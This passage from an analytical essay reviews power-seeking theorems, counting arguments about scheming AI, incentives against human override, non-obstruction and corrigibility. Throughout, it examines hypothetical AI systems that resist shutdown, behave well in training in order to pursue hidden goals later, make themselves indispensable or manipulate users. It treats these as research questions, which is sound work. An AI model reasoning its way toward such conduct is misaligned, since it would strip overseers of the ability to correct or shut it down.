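The original proof guarantees only that the larger set of options is at least as good as the smaller one for at least half of every orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a stronger result for cases where the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. In these cases, n different swaps each turn a reward function that favours the smaller set into a different one that favours the larger, so the larger set is at least as good for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. With nine alternatives to shutdown, this gives 90%, which matches the direct count.

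The theorems also hold for agents that don't act optimally. A simplified Pac-Man game ends when a ghost kills the player or when the player eats a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. The table shows how many of the six assignments make each result more likely under different decision rules.

| How the agent chooses | Fruit more likely | Equally likely | Ghost more likely |
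|---|---|---|---|
| The highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random, with much better odds for higher values | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random, ignoring the values | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as the values here, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Every rule in the table except the last meets their definition. This makes the result much more general, but it also means the result depends little on what an agent wants. An agent that tries to get the worst ending avoids the ghost as often as one that tries to get the best. An agent that ignores the values also usually avoids it, because there are two kinds of fruit and only one ghost.

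The same paper applies the idea to training. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, treasure is scattered across many rooms. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so rewards outside it can't affect what the algorithm learns. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms learns to stay in the first room if the key there is worth more than a sword further on, and learns to leave if we swap the two values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally easier to redirect, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function.

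### Environments where the swaps fail

Critics in online discussions proposed several environments where these tendencies weaken or disappear. In one, five states lie in a row, ending in shutdown, and the agent can stay where it is or move forward but never go back. Staying in the first state keeps the most options open, but most reward functions favour moving on and giving up that power, because the best state is usually further along. If the rewards are all different, an average-reward agent moves on from the first state in 80% of arrangements of the rewards. From the second state it does so in 75%, and from the third in 67%.

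Turner replied that only 20% of arrangements take the agent all the way to shutdown. This is correct, and the theorem about final states predicts it. The theorems about single actions don't apply, because they require the two actions to lead to separate sets of final states, and here an agent that stays can still move forward later. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which one route keeps three final states available and has a power of 3/4, while another goes more directly to two of them and has a power of 2/3. Two thirds of random objectives favour the route with less power.

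Randomness is a more serious problem. If the ghosts in Pac-Man move unpredictably, dying now leads to one known final state, but no strategy for staying alive guarantees a particular final state, so the options from staying alive no longer contain an exact copy of dying.

A small example shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose an agent can either shut down or continue, and continuing leads to A or B with equal probability. The three outcomes have values of 1, 0.6 and 0, in some order. If shutdown has the 1, continuing is worth 0.3 on average, and if shutdown has the 0.6, continuing is worth 0.5. Shutdown is therefore best in four of the six arrangements. If we replace 0.6 with 0.4, it is best in only two. The majority favours shutdown in one orbit and continuing in the other, so counting within orbits doesn't establish which option most reward functions favour. Turner and colleagues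 acknowledge that irregular randomness can break the symmetry they need, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise.

Another dispute concerned Turner and colleagues' suggestion that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because an agent with an intact vase has more options. Critics answered that every objective that prefers the vase intact has a mirror image that prefers it broken, and that many objectives ignore it. Both claims can be true if breaking the vase saves no time. An agent that leaves the vase intact for now can still break it later, so optimal policies can tend not to break it at the next step even if half of the objectives that care about it eventually want it broken.

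If a robot can save a step by going through a vase, an objective that ignores vases favours breaking it. A designer who wants the robot to cross a room could easily write such an objective, even though drawing a random reward for every state would almost never produce one.

The critics also complained that the paper doesn't explain in simple terms which environments it covers. Turner agreed that it needed a clearer explanation, but said the theorems applied to almost every environment he wanted to reason about, apart from known exceptions such as environments the agent can't fully observe.

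### What reshuffled objectives say about a particular agent

Even where the conditions hold, the objection remains that reshuffled versions of an agent's values don't motivate the agent. Thorstad considers a more charitable interpretation, that an agent which favours shutdown is *lucky*, because slightly different training could have given it one of the many arrangements of values that don't favour shutdown. But the model in the 2021 paper doesn't include training or learning of values, so it gives no way to tell which arrangements were close alternatives and which were never likely.

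The best reply is that developers want retargetable training methods, meaning ones they can direct at many different tasks. If changing the reward changes what the resulting system pursues, people will use some of the other objectives too. This makes it plausible that a flexible method will sometimes produce agents with a reason to avoid shutdown. It doesn't show how often, because people don't choose tasks by shuffling rewards. For example, swapping the rewards for a clean kitchen and a burning one gives another reward function in the same orbit, but no customer would want a system trained on it.

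Another reply is that objectives that favour power are never much more complicated than those that don't. We can take a program that computes a reward function favouring shutdown and add a short instruction that swaps the rewards of two states. If each extra bit of program halves an objective's probability and the swap takes c bits, the new objective has at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability of the old one, so a preference for simple objectives can't rule out power-seeking ones. This bound is weak, because the factor is about one in a million when c = 20, and c can grow with the complexity of the environment.

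### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad also tests the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

In the earlier example with nine ordinary states, suppose that Dreamland has 90. The agent now has 99 places to settle, and the best one is in Dreamland for 90/99 of the orbit, or about 91%. By the same reasoning that gave 90% of arrangements in favour of avoiding shutdown, 91% now favour staying in Dreamland forever.

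If defenders of the theorems accept this conclusion, the danger is easy to remove, because developers only have to teach AI systems about Dreamland. If they reject it, the natural reason is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this second answer but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If the agent treats 90 dream states much like one shutdown state, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

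The second answer is more believable, and we can try to save the argument by counting only differences that affect reward under plausible objectives. An objective that depends only on the outside world gives every state in Dreamland the same reward, so Dreamland counts as one state and is best in 10% of arrangements. If one objective in ten does distinguish between dream states, the overall share that favours Dreamland is 0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 10%, or about 18%. This approach is reasonable, but the answer now depends on a distribution over objectives, which counting within orbits was meant to avoid.

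One could also reply that Dreamland has to run on a computer. An agent that wants to spend a long time there has a reason to protect that computer before entering, and perhaps to gain power to do so. Thorstad's model leaves this out by making Dreamland permanent. This objection is a good reason to doubt that Dreamland would solve the problem in practice, but it relies on facts about computers rather than on the theorem.

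How we count states also matters for ordinary shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a terminal state. The rest of the world, however, carries on after a machine switches off. A gardening robot might leave a garden in any of nine arrangements, and then either stay on or switch itself off. That gives 18 final states, and the robot is off in nine of them. If their rewards are all different, being off is best for half of each orbit. The earlier figure was 10% because we treated every future in which the agent is off as the same state. If the objective is only about the garden, the robot loses nothing by switching off once it has finished.

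### From avoiding shutdown to seizing power

Thorstad argues that even if most objectives favour avoiding shutdown, this is far from showing that AI systems are likely to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument for catastrophe requires. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he notes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

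The formal definition of power doesn't close this gap. An agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its objectives, which could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when, or why, seeking power in their sense disempowers others. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

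Thorstad mostly treats shutdown avoidance as a later step in the argument, a reply to anyone who says we could simply turn off a system that was already trying to take over. But resistance to shutdown can be dangerous even in a system with no such ambition, because switching a machine off is one of the main ways to deal with a mistake in its objective. If people are determined to switch the machine off, it can stop them only by gaining some power over them. Whether that is a problem depends on its objective. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, we would want a robotic mapmaker to prevent its own deactivation if it shared our interests.

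Counting objectives also ignores how much an agent gains by staying on. An average-reward agent has unlimited patience, so it accepts any temporary loss of reward for the smallest permanent improvement. But if an agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and gains 0.01 per step from avoiding shutdown, its total discounted gain is only about 1. If resisting shutdown would lose it more reward than that, it does better to let people switch it off.

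These objections weaken the theorems as an argument for catastrophe, but they don't show the underlying idea is wrong. Tarsney also thinks the theorems make substantial assumptions about an agent's situation, but still sees "something importantly right" in the idea that power is useful for most goals. Thorstad had already asked, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, how much we can learn from such theorems about existential risk from AI.

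### Turner's later view

Turner has become one of the strongest critics of this work. In May 2023 he added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, an earlier post arguing that the tendency grows stronger as more options are at stake. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

He objected mainly that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In modern training, the reward function usually determines how the algorithm adjusts a neural network, and a high reward makes the behaviour that preceded it more likely. The resulting network may have learned to do things that earned reward without having reward as its goal, so the system may end up pursuing a different objective from the one its designer wrote down, if it pursues any.

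Turner also objected that real policies are not optimal. An appendix to the 2021 paper uses a lottery to illustrate this problem. Some policy chooses the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. If an agent doesn't know which of a vast number of actions leads to a valuable state, access to that state may be worth very little to it. The work with Tadepalli removes the need for optimality, but it still relies on speculation to connect different reward settings with different goals inside a trained system.

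More recently, Turner has rejected counting possibilities as a way to predict what training will produce. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems. Almost every function that answers those 992 correctly gets most of the others wrong. Someone counting functions would therefore expect a network that can't add, but the trained network correctly answered problems it had not seen.

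He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about a system that plans ahead using goals represented inside it. For such a system, the relevant distribution is over the goals that training produces, and we can't find that distribution by reshuffling rewards.

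## Random goals compared with trained goals

To predict how a real AI system will behave, we need to know which objectives its training is likely to give it. Much of the philosophical debate has been about a simpler case, in which we know nothing about the system's objectives and treat them as random. Two philosophers who have studied this case in detail disagree about whether such a system would tend to protect itself.

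### Even odds between any two acts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as surviving, gathering resources and stopping anyone from changing their goals. He called this instrumental convergence. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the idea by drawing an agent's desires at random. A desire function gives a number to every possible world, meaning every way things could turn out. Gallow puts three main constraints on the draw:

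- Every world has the same average value, μ.
- Values are symmetric around μ, so a world is as likely to be worth 3 more than μ as 3 less.
- The value of one world tells us nothing about the value of another.

The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected value. In any one-off decision, it is equally likely to prefer either of two acts whose expected consequences differ. This is because every desire function that favours the first act has an equally likely counterpart that favours the second, in which a world that was worth 3 more than μ is worth 3 less. This holds even if the first act protects the agent's life and the second endangers it.

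With three or more acts, the odds can differ. If values follow bell curves of equal width, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that might lead to several worlds averages their values, so it is less often extremely good or bad than an act with one certain outcome. Suppose one of three acts has a certain outcome and each of the others leads to one of two worlds with equal probability. The certain act is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Gallow sees no reason why gathering resources would leave less to chance in general, and thinks enhancing its own mind may leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

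Agents with random goals also tend to keep more choices open. Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day for five days, and the game ends when it takes one. If the values of the prizes all come from the same distribution, the first prize is the best in one case out of five, so the agent waits on the first day in the other four. The same count made shutdown best for 1/(k + 1) of an orbit.

A similar counting argument favours keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can choose between a and b with its present desires, or first adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires leaves two possible worlds open, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three.

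Gallow finds no comparable tendency towards survival, because an option that leads to more choices can also carry a greater risk of death. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a five in six chance of surviving. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, while many start with roulette, so an agent that picks a plan at random and sticks to it will usually play roulette.

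This works only because the safe option ends the agent's choices. In more ordinary cases, being switched off ends them. If shutdown leads to one world and staying on lets the agent choose between four, Gallow's reasoning implies that the agent stays on 80% of the time. So Gallow has shown that random desires don't favour survival in every decision, but they may still strongly favour it in many.

### Tarsney's random agent

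Tarsney also starts from ignorance but assumes less about the distribution. It must be symmetric, which here means that swapping the values of outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely. It must also be regular, so every region of possible utility functions with positive volume has positive probability, and it must give probability zero to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. The values of different outcomes don't have to be independent, and a utility function doesn't have to be as likely as its upside-down version.

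A lottery gives a probability to each outcome, and an agent's position in a decision determines which lotteries it can choose from. Tarsney defines four ways one position can give an agent more power than another, and proves how a random agent would choose between the two positions. Each result holds for every distribution that meets the constraints.

| What the more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
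|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More than 50% |
| A range that extends beyond the other position's lotteries in every direction | 100% |
| The same as the first row, but only after we relabel the outcomes | At least 50% |
| The same as the second row, but only after we relabel the outcomes | More than 50% |

In the second row, an agent can take its favourite lottery from the weaker position and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The stronger position always offers this improved lottery, so every agent that isn't completely indifferent chooses the stronger position.

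The third row allows an even split. Suppose going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to outcomes A, B and C, while going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels A and B, going down offers the same probabilities as going up, plus a second option. But agents that prefer A to B go up and agents that prefer B to A go down, and each preference is equally likely.

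Tarsney uses the first row to argue that survival is a convergent goal. A dead agent gets a single lottery, which a living agent can roughly match by doing nothing. The same argument applies to free information, because the agent can ignore it. Money and computing power nearly fit the second row if they help with every goal. An agent would accept some risk of a bad outcome to gain that kind of power.

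But many positions can't be ranked. In Tarsney's example with ten outcomes, agents that are easy to please want to rule out the worst outcome, while agents that are hard to please want to raise the chance of the best. The general proof covers any case with three or more outcomes. Regularity allows 99.9% of agents to be easy to please, though not all of them. Whichever position a ranking puts first, nearly all random agents prefer the other under some permitted distribution. No single measure of power can therefore predict every choice an agent makes when we know nothing about its goals.

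The exception is an agent with a chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No other position is better under any objective. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change.

How much an agent would risk for such power still depends on its goals. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and leaving the world as it is is worth v. The agent gambles if its chance of success is greater than v. An agent content with the world (v = 0.9) needs a better than 90% chance, while one that finds almost nothing of value in it (v = 0.01) will gamble on a 2% chance. Tarsney expects us to learn relatively little from these results about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful have rivals and pursuing power is risky.

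### Why Gallow and Tarsney disagree

For one-off choices, the difference comes from Gallow's second constraint. In the previous section's example of shutting down or continuing to an uncertain outcome, shutdown was best in four of six arrangements of the values 1, 0.6 and 0, but in only two of six when 0.4 replaced 0.6. Subtracting each value from 1 turns one set into the other, so Gallow's constraints make the two sets equally likely, and shutdown is best exactly half the time. Tarsney's constraints don't determine which set is more likely, so they don't determine how often shutdown is best.

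The disagreement about survival comes more from how the two philosophers describe outcomes. Tarsney's argument requires a living agent to be able to get the same outcomes as a dead one. Gallow thinks the description of an outcome should include what the agent did to bring it about, because a real agent may care about that. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π, for example, might prefer not to take time off to seize more resources. If the description includes this, two different acts can never lead to the same outcome. No position can then offer every lottery that another does, and the first two rows of the table never apply.

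Suppose a robot can switch itself off, which leaves a garden full of roses, or stay on and choose between roses and tulips. If its objective is only about flowers, half of all objectives favour tulips, so the robot stays on. The other half make it indifferent, and if it tosses a coin in those cases, it stays on 75% of the time overall. Gallow instead counts three worlds, treating roses with the robot on and roses with the robot off as separate. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, staying on is best two times in three. The odds are similar, but a third of all objectives now favour switching off, compared with none before.

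Neither description fits every human goal. Someone who wants roses usually doesn't mind whether the robot is still running, so drawing separate values for the two cases gives too much weight to objectives that nobody has. But people also care about how outcomes come about. If they want to govern themselves, an agent that has taken control can't give them self-government, however many other outcomes it can produce. Tarsney accepts that absolute power is arguably impossible when we describe outcomes finely enough.

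Tarsney also considers agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. If that aversion can be arbitrarily strong, no result holds with probability one any more. Tarsney suggests that the weaker results could still hold, because someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think an aversion to power more likely than an attraction to it. But developers do know something about their systems, since they can train them to dislike seeking power, though whether this works depends on the training.

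### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, narrow the set of all reward functions to the training-compatible ones. A reward function is training-compatible if everything the agent learned to do in training is optimal for it. They assume that the agent learns one of these reward functions as its goal and that each is equally likely.

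They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent can move straight to one such state and stay there. Staying is then worth ten times that state's reward. If the reward for shutdown is 5 and the reward for the other state is 0.4, shutting down is worth 5 and staying is worth 4. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.4 and staying is worth 50.

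The agent saw neither state in training, so the swapped reward function fits the training data as well as the original. With n such states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown. For nine states this is 90%, the same figure as before.

The figure is the same because training doesn't affect this step. The swaps only work if the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training, and if it never experienced that shutdown state during training. For states like these, nothing the agent learned affects an even draw from the compatible goals. Even if a developer had rewarded the agent a thousand times for shutting down on request, this would not influence what it did the next time, as long as the state was new.

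This could be roughly right for a system that learned a separate reward for every state. But systems that learn general features, such as whether a person has asked them to stop, would carry those lessons over to new situations, and they might carry over the wrong ones. Krakovna and Kramar give the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its training was compatible with either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the end. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

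Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions and hope others will relax them. The most important is that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals compatible with it. Without that assumption, we can't infer how likely a trained agent is to avoid shutdown from the share of compatible goals that favour avoiding it.

### The dispute over counting arguments

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects to the same kind of assumption in arguments about scheming. A scheming system behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes the argument that a system needs a fairly specific goal to behave well for honest reasons, while almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to behave well in training. On this argument, there are more possible schemers, so we should expect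 training to find one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are only a reason to take scheming seriously.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. One of their examples is the addition experiment described earlier, where counting functions would wrongly lead us to expect a network that can't add. Networks that fail like this are possible, though. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their training data but did no better than chance on new data. These networks were often very similar to a normally trained network that got 98.5% right.

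Behind such arguments is the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that this line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what we choose at random:

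| What we choose at random | Chance that the line is longer |
|---|---|
| Its two ends on the circle | 1/3 |
| Its distance from the centre | 1/2 |
| The position of its midpoint inside the circle | 1/4 |

A "random goal" is just as ambiguous until somebody specifies how to draw it.

Defenders of counting arguments replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that we should count the programs or networks that implement a function, because a simple function leaves more of the program free to vary. Suppose programs have 20 bits, and 1,000 functions memorise the training data while one follows the general rule. If each memorising function takes up 18 bits, the other two bits can be anything, so four programs implement each function and 4,000 programs memorise. If the rule takes up only 5 bits, 32,768 programs implement it. Memorising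 functions outnumber the rule by 1,000 to 1, but programs that implement the rule outnumber memorising programs by about 8 to 1. This kind of counting argument correctly predicts that networks can learn.

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes defends the counting argument for scheming. He argues that a short program could give a system an arbitrary goal, and the system could work out for itself that it should behave well in training. There are far more ways to fill in an arbitrary goal, he says, than to specify helpfulness. He adds that this applies only to systems already capable of such planning, and that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom. He also accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against deception, though possibly by a tiny amount.

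Another commenter asked what counting goals adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost all possible guesses about its chance of heads are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true chance is close to 0.6. The same commenter pointed out that Langosco and colleagues fixed the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training levels. A huge number of strange goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agent still learned to go for the coin. Byrnes replied that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme, so we can learn little from their success about systems that could.

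In a similar exchange under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter argued that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space we might draw from, unless somebody added very specific information. The author replied with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would produce one with legs, but evolution produces legs easily. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably produces systems that won't kill us. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but less when the count is further from how developers train these systems.

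This conclusion seems right, because we can't predict anything from a count of goals without a distribution over them, and the relevant distribution is the one training produces. Hubinger would be happy to count over the parameters of real networks but doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do so effectively.

The same ignorance undermines confident optimism. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but refuting one argument for scheming doesn't make it that unlikely. They give other reasons, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. This is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. The success of ordinary training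 doesn't justify it either, because a competent schemer would pass the same tests.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained systems contain a separate goal to count. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through more plans, it would probably tell the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, but it wouldn't blackmail the hospital's managers. If they are right, we need to ask which behaviours training is likely to produce in new situations, and a distribution over goals may be the wrong thing to look for.

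### An incentive that needs no distribution

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark tries to avoid the problem by deriving an incentive against human override without assuming any distribution over goals. Suppose an agent expects to achieve X if nobody intervenes, people will intervene with probability p, and an intervention would reduce what it achieves by L. Its expected achievement is X − pL, so for any goal with a positive L, the agent does better if p is lower.

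The derivation is valid. It is a worst-case claim about every goal in a stated set, but Clark has to restrict that set heavily. The agent must treat its objective as settled and see no chance that an override would correct a mistake, either in the goal or in how it pursues it. An assistant that wants to do what its users want learns something when they stop it, so it may prefer to let them. The agent must also have complete and consistent preferences, which excludes a leading proposal for agents that accept shutdown. We still need a distribution over trained agents to know how often they meet these conditions.

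Clark's argument does show that a well-intentioned objective can still fall inside the set. One example is a goal that adds up the welfare of 8 billion people, of whom 1,000 can override the system. If the system gained control over those 1,000 and destroyed all of their welfare but nobody else's, the total would fall by about one part in eight million. An agent that expected to raise total welfare by one part in a million once nobody could override it would still expect a net gain. Many people would consider this a good objective for a machine, so a claim of danger can cover human objectives too. The calculation changes if the agent expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, because controlling them would then cause a loss that doesn't shrink as the population grows.

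Clark concedes that an agent with an incentive to do something may not do it. If p is 0.1 and L is 50, halving p gains the agent 2.5, so it will do this only if it loses less than 2.5 in the process. The agent might also lose least by complying, or by becoming so useful that nobody wants to intervene. The measurements of power-seeking that Clark cites come from gridworlds. As of August 2026, Clark considered it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

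## Guarantees that cover a range of human goals

The results in the last two sections concern goals an AI might have, and AUP protects the AI's own ability to pursue random goals. Other researchers try to protect people's ability to pursue goals they might have. With this approach, the designer doesn't need to know which goal is right, but does have to decide which goals and which people to include.

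### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Turner proposed a criterion called non-obstruction. Let S be a set of goals that people might have. For each goal P in S, we ask what people would do if P were their goal, and how well they would then achieve it with the AI switched on and with it switched off. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in S,

where V_P is the expected value for goal P. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't require a distribution. It also implies something about averages: if no goal in S loses, people's average ability to achieve their goals can't fall under any distribution over S.

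Turner's example is a game with three possible endings: pancakes, donuts and dogs. A person who leaves the AI off can choose donuts or dogs. If they switch it on, the AI picks one of the three and the person has no further say. Ignoring ties, there are six ways to rank the endings. The table shows the number of rankings under which the person does worse, equally well or better with the AI on. In the last row, the person also tells the AI what they want, which isn't a move in the original game.

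| What the AI does once it is on | Worse | Same | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks pancakes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always picks donuts | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always picks dogs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Picks what the person asks for | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The AI that always picks pancakes gives people something they can't get by themselves, but it is also obstructive for the most rankings. Only the last AI is non-obstructive for all six. It follows a single policy, but the outcome still depends on what the person wants, because the AI responds to what the person does to pursue their goal.

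The criterion also excludes harmful manipulation without needing a definition of it. If an AI gets you to buy blue shoes no matter which kind you wanted, it obstructs most of the preferences you could have had about shoes.

The set S can't contain every possible goal. Any AI that is running obstructs the goal of never switching on an AI, and most of us would want an AI to obstruct someone whose goal is torture. But if S is too narrow, it leaves out goals that people hold or may come to hold. An AI that took over the world and perfectly carried out our present values would be non-obstructive for those values but would obstruct most others. The exceptional set here is everything outside S, and the designer chooses it deliberately.

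Comparing outcomes with the AI on and off can also mislead. If another AI is about to kill everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone first is non-obstructive. And if switching on a friendly AI sets off a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of events, the friendly AI is obstructive, because the criterion depends on what happens and not on what the AI was trying to do.

Finally, V_P depends on how well people would pursue P. An AI designed to make paperclips would hardly obstruct people who were superintelligent. An AI that gives people money and then switches itself off helps with almost any goal, if people spend the money sensibly. If designers assume that people are more competent than they are, an AI can pass the test by creating a world where real people would fare badly, because the more competent people the designers assumed would thrive in it.

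Turner intended non-obstruction as a way to understand what we want from AI, not as a rule for an AI to follow. Nobody can work out what people would do for every goal they might have.

### When the baseline already favours one goal

One critic asked what the world would look like without the AI. Even without it, people will probably become very good at shaping the future, for instance by building a different AI, and they may pursue the wrong goal. Suppose that for many of the goals in S, people would mistakenly create a utopia for lovers of 1980s hairstyles. The baseline is then extremely high for the hairstyle goal and low for the others.

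At first, people with the hairstyle goal and people with the other goals would behave the same way, so the AI can't treat them differently. If it warned them about the mistake, they would take time to think, and because of the delay the hairstyle goal would be met slightly less well. A non-obstructive AI therefore can't give the warning. It may even have to lock in the hairstyles early and irreversibly, because it expects people to change their minds.

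More generally, the criterion doesn't allow any goal to lose a little so that others can gain a lot. Suppose S has 100 goals. One AI improves the result for a single goal by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Another reduces the result for that goal by 1 and improves the other 99 by 10 each. The average gain is 0.01 for the first AI and 9.89 for the second, but only the first is non-obstructive.

Turner and the critic agreed that allowing a small margin would fix this. For example, for every goal in S, an AI might have to preserve at least 98% of the value people could otherwise attain. The second AI now passes if the goal that loses 1 was worth at least 50 to begin with. A warning is also acceptable if it leads people to a plan that works 99% as well for one goal and much better for another. The critic thought even a few thousand years of reflection would probably reduce the value attainable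 for the narrow goal by less than 2%.

This seems to deal with the likeliest cases, but a percentage only makes sense if the scale has a meaningful zero. A fall from 100 to 97 breaks the 98% rule. If we add 100 to every payoff, which changes nobody's preferences, the same fall is from 200 to 197, which satisfies the rule. Small losses can also accumulate: if each new AI has to preserve 98% of what its predecessor left, a goal can lose half its value after 35 AIs.

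The two still disagreed about how often the baseline would be so uneven. Turner expected people to find reasonable ways of pursuing many different goals, partly because strategies that work for one goal can often be copied for another. The critic thought this assumed people wouldn't make the mistakes that make AI dangerous. The critic also wanted a way to calculate the right margin for a given S, but didn't have one. An earlier suggestion, to maximise the total value over all goals in S, would have allowed large losses on individual goals, and the critic later decided that it missed the point.

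### Non-obstruction and obeying shutdown

Non-obstruction is appealing partly because it explains why we might want corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't manipulate them. If we can stop an AI whenever it starts to do harm, we don't have to specify our goals perfectly beforehand. Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

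*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves a guarantee that covers a range of human goals. In its model, the AI acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI then either shuts down or doesn't. The AI is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down when the human asks. The human is *vigilant* if they ask whenever shutting down has a higher expected value than continuing, given what they know. The paper shows that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's goals and behaviour that keeps the human vigilant.

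One direction of this is fairly obvious, because a vigilant human asks the AI to stop whenever continuing would be worse, and an obedient AI stops.

The proof of the other direction takes an AI that might disobey and constructs a goal for which disobedience would be a disaster. Suppose the AI disobeys one time in a million and is worth 1 to the human the rest of the time. If the human's goal assigns −2 million to disobedience, the expected value of leaving the AI on is about −1, and shutting it down would be better. The proof works for any chance of disobedience, however small, because there is no limit on how negative a value a goal can assign to it. This makes the guarantee very strong, but it also means that an AI could fail it solely because of goals that nobody has.

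Carey and Everitt also describe a chatbot that disobeys its user but still shuts down when it should. It manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it has worked out whether the user is better off with or without the conversation, and it continues or stops accordingly. This serves the user's present goal, but if that goal changed to simply being obeyed, the chatbot would have an expected value of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. An AI can therefore serve our present goal and still leave us without control if that goal changes.

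Carey and Everitt compare leaving the AI running with shutting it down after it has already acted, whereas Turner compares it with never having switched the AI on. An AI can therefore count as non-obstructive by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a hospital's power supply, so that patients end up worse off by 10 if it continues and by 100 if it is shut down. A vigilant human would let it continue, even though everyone would have been better off without it. To exclude such cases, Carey and Everitt add a third condition, *caution*, which requires that shutting the AI down never leaves people below a neutral level of expected value.

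Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true goal. A designer who could specify that goal exactly could build an AI to pursue it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and suggest that methods like AUP could encourage caution without exact knowledge of human values. (More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation* describes training an AI on how well each action would serve its original goal if it rejected all updates, which led agents in simple tests to accept shutdown and changes to their goals.)

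### Objectives that increase human power

Non-obstruction only requires an AI not to make things worse. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes giving an AI the objective of making people more able to achieve whatever goals they might have, so the AI never has to guess what anyone wants.

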